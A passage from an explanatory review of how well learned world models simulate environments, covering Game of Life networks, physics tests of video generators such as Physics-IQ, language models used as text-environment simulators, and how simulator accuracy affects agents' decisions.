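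The last problem concerns diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a prediction. They usually generate all the frames together, so they work on later frames before the earlier ones are final. One such model completed 42.2% of predictions for the Game of Life. When Guo and Liu had the same trained network finish each frame before starting the next, it completed 99.9%. The network had learned the rule but did not apply it reliably when it generated all the frames together.

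Generating frames in order raised the success rate for billiard balls only from 99.2% to 100%. A ball's later position follows directly from its current position and velocity, much as a planet's does from its ellipse. The Game of Life has no such shortcut, so the network has to apply the rule one step at a time.

Guo and Liu knew the rule and chose their changes to suit it, so these results don't show how to repair a simulator of a world whose rules are unknown. Some of their specially designed networks also failed to learn the whole rule. A convolutional network that looked at two adjacent frames completed 99.7% of predictions, and every imperfect copy lacked a detector for one of the two rarest situations, each of which applied to about 0.2% of cells. Longer training did not add the missing detectors. Such rare cases hardly affect the average loss, as in the disc-dropping game.

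A network can also get a perfect score by looking up answers. One network with 2,600 parameters made no errors on new rules as long as the frames showed every entry it needed. Its score fell to 42.2% when Guo and Liu withheld an entry that it could have worked out from another by using a regularity built into the rules. A larger version reached 99.5% with more retrieval steps and training that emphasised such cases.

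### Video generators and the laws of motion

Video generators face a harder problem because they must infer both the objects and the rules from images. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether such models can discover physical laws from video. They trained standard video models on simulated videos of simple, untextured shapes that moved and collided according to classical mechanics.

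The models generalised perfectly to new videos that resembled the training data, and scaling improved their results on tests that combined familiar elements in new ways. But they failed on tests outside the training range, and Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone is not enough for video models to uncover fundamental physical laws.

The errors suggested that the models instead imitated the closest training example. Closeness seemed to depend most on colour, then size, then velocity, and least on shape, even though predicting the motion requires velocity and not colour. For example, if a model trained only on red balls and blue squares is given a video of a blue ball to continue, it may turn the ball into a square, because the squares match its colour.

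This case-based behaviour is hard to check in video generators trained on ordinary footage. *PhysWeep* (2026) tests whether these generators return to familiar values when a prompt asks for unusual ones. In 110 attempts to generate a pendulum swinging outside the normal range, LTX-Video produced one clip that passed the study's checks.

Other tests compare generated videos with real ones. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) introduced Physics-IQ, a set of 66 filmed experiments involving solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. Models that start from an image receive one frame and a text description and have to generate the next five seconds. Motamed and colleagues found that the models they tested, including Sora and Runway, had severely limited physical understanding.

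Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later audited the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a paintbrush as rotating on a rotating platform, when only the brush rotated. After they corrected these problems and revised the scoring, the ranking of six models changed considerably.

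The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and the revised score uses the match between the two recordings as a baseline. It measures how well the generated movement matches the real movement in place, timing and amount, and how much the pixels differ, then compares each result with the baseline. If the moving regions overlap by 0.3 between the generated and real videos, and by 0.6 between the two real videos, the model gets 0.5 on that measure. The final score is the average of the four measures, each capped at 1. A perfect score means that the generated video resembles the first recording at least as closely as the second recording does on all four measures.

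In July, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported 40.4% for its model LingBot-Video and 39.5% for Cosmos 3. By September, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported 45.5%, the highest of the 17 models it compared. The LingBot-Video and StrucPhysVideo scores are self-reported. Current models fall well short of reproducing the experiments, but the score does not distinguish getting a physical law wrong from other errors, such as misjudging an object's speed from a single image.

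Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes more encouraging results from Google DeepMind's Veo 3. In tests of more than 18,000 generated videos, the model could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without specific training on those tasks. This is evidence of broad generalisation, but Veo 3 may have seen many floating objects in its training data. Kang and colleagues controlled what their models saw, so their test of extrapolation is more informative, although their models were much simpler.

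### Language models as simulators

A language model can simulate an environment in words. Given an action such as "open the drawer", it predicts the description that the environment would return. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). They compared models that received only a prompt with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that they trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table shows how often each model predicted the next state exactly.

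| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

Training made a large difference, but some of that difference probably came from learning the exact wording. A prompted model gets no credit for correctly predicting that a drawer is empty if its wording differs from the expected text. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, Li and colleagues also gave the simulator a full description of the initial state, including things the agent could not see, so it only had to update a known state.

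To test longer rollouts, they had other language models act as agents inside the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. With the trained Qwen model as the simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the simulator has to invent search results. The measure is lenient, because a plan can succeed even if the simulator got many details wrong.

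The simulator was less reliable for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o, the agent in its training data. When Li and colleagues trained it on 4,000 records from GPT-4o in SciWorld, the ratio for the weaker agent GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. With the same number of records from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, that ratio rose to 0.81. Varied routes also seem to have helped the Manhattan network learn the map. For the agents that supplied the varied records, however, the average ratio fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79.

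### How much accuracy is enough

A simulator with obvious faults can still improve an agent's decisions if the agent uses it briefly. In WebShop, an agent can't undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues let it simulate the checkout before buying and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With at most two such checks, all seven agents they tested succeeded more often. GPT-4-turbo improved from 17.7% to 33.3%, and the others improved by 1 to 6 percentage points. The simulator only had to predict whether the purchase would succeed, not a long sequence of pages. Allowing more checks did not reliably help.

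Longer rollouts need a more accurate simulator or more input from the real environment. When Li and colleagues started WebShop rollouts with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The search results supplied the shop's products, which the simulator had no way to predict, so it mainly had to predict the effects of the agent's actions.

Robotics researchers also want to test an entire control program in simulated video before they run it on a robot. Errors then matter for the whole length of the task. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) found that such simulators often use latent states that are good for reconstructing images but hard to predict. They illustrate this with artificial observations that contain two numbers describing a moving object and 100 numbers of random noise. An encoder trained only to reconstruct the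 observations has to preserve the noise, which no dynamics network can predict, while one trained only for prediction keeps little except information about the object.

Training for both goals reduced the error in predicting the next latent state almost fiftyfold, with nearly the same reconstruction quality. On real robot videos, the method reduced image errors by 15% to 24% in unfamiliar scenes and over long rollouts. Its estimates of whether control programs succeeded also matched tests on real robots more closely, raising the correlation by up to 0.45. More faithful predictions therefore seem worth the effort when a simulator has to replace the environment throughout a task.
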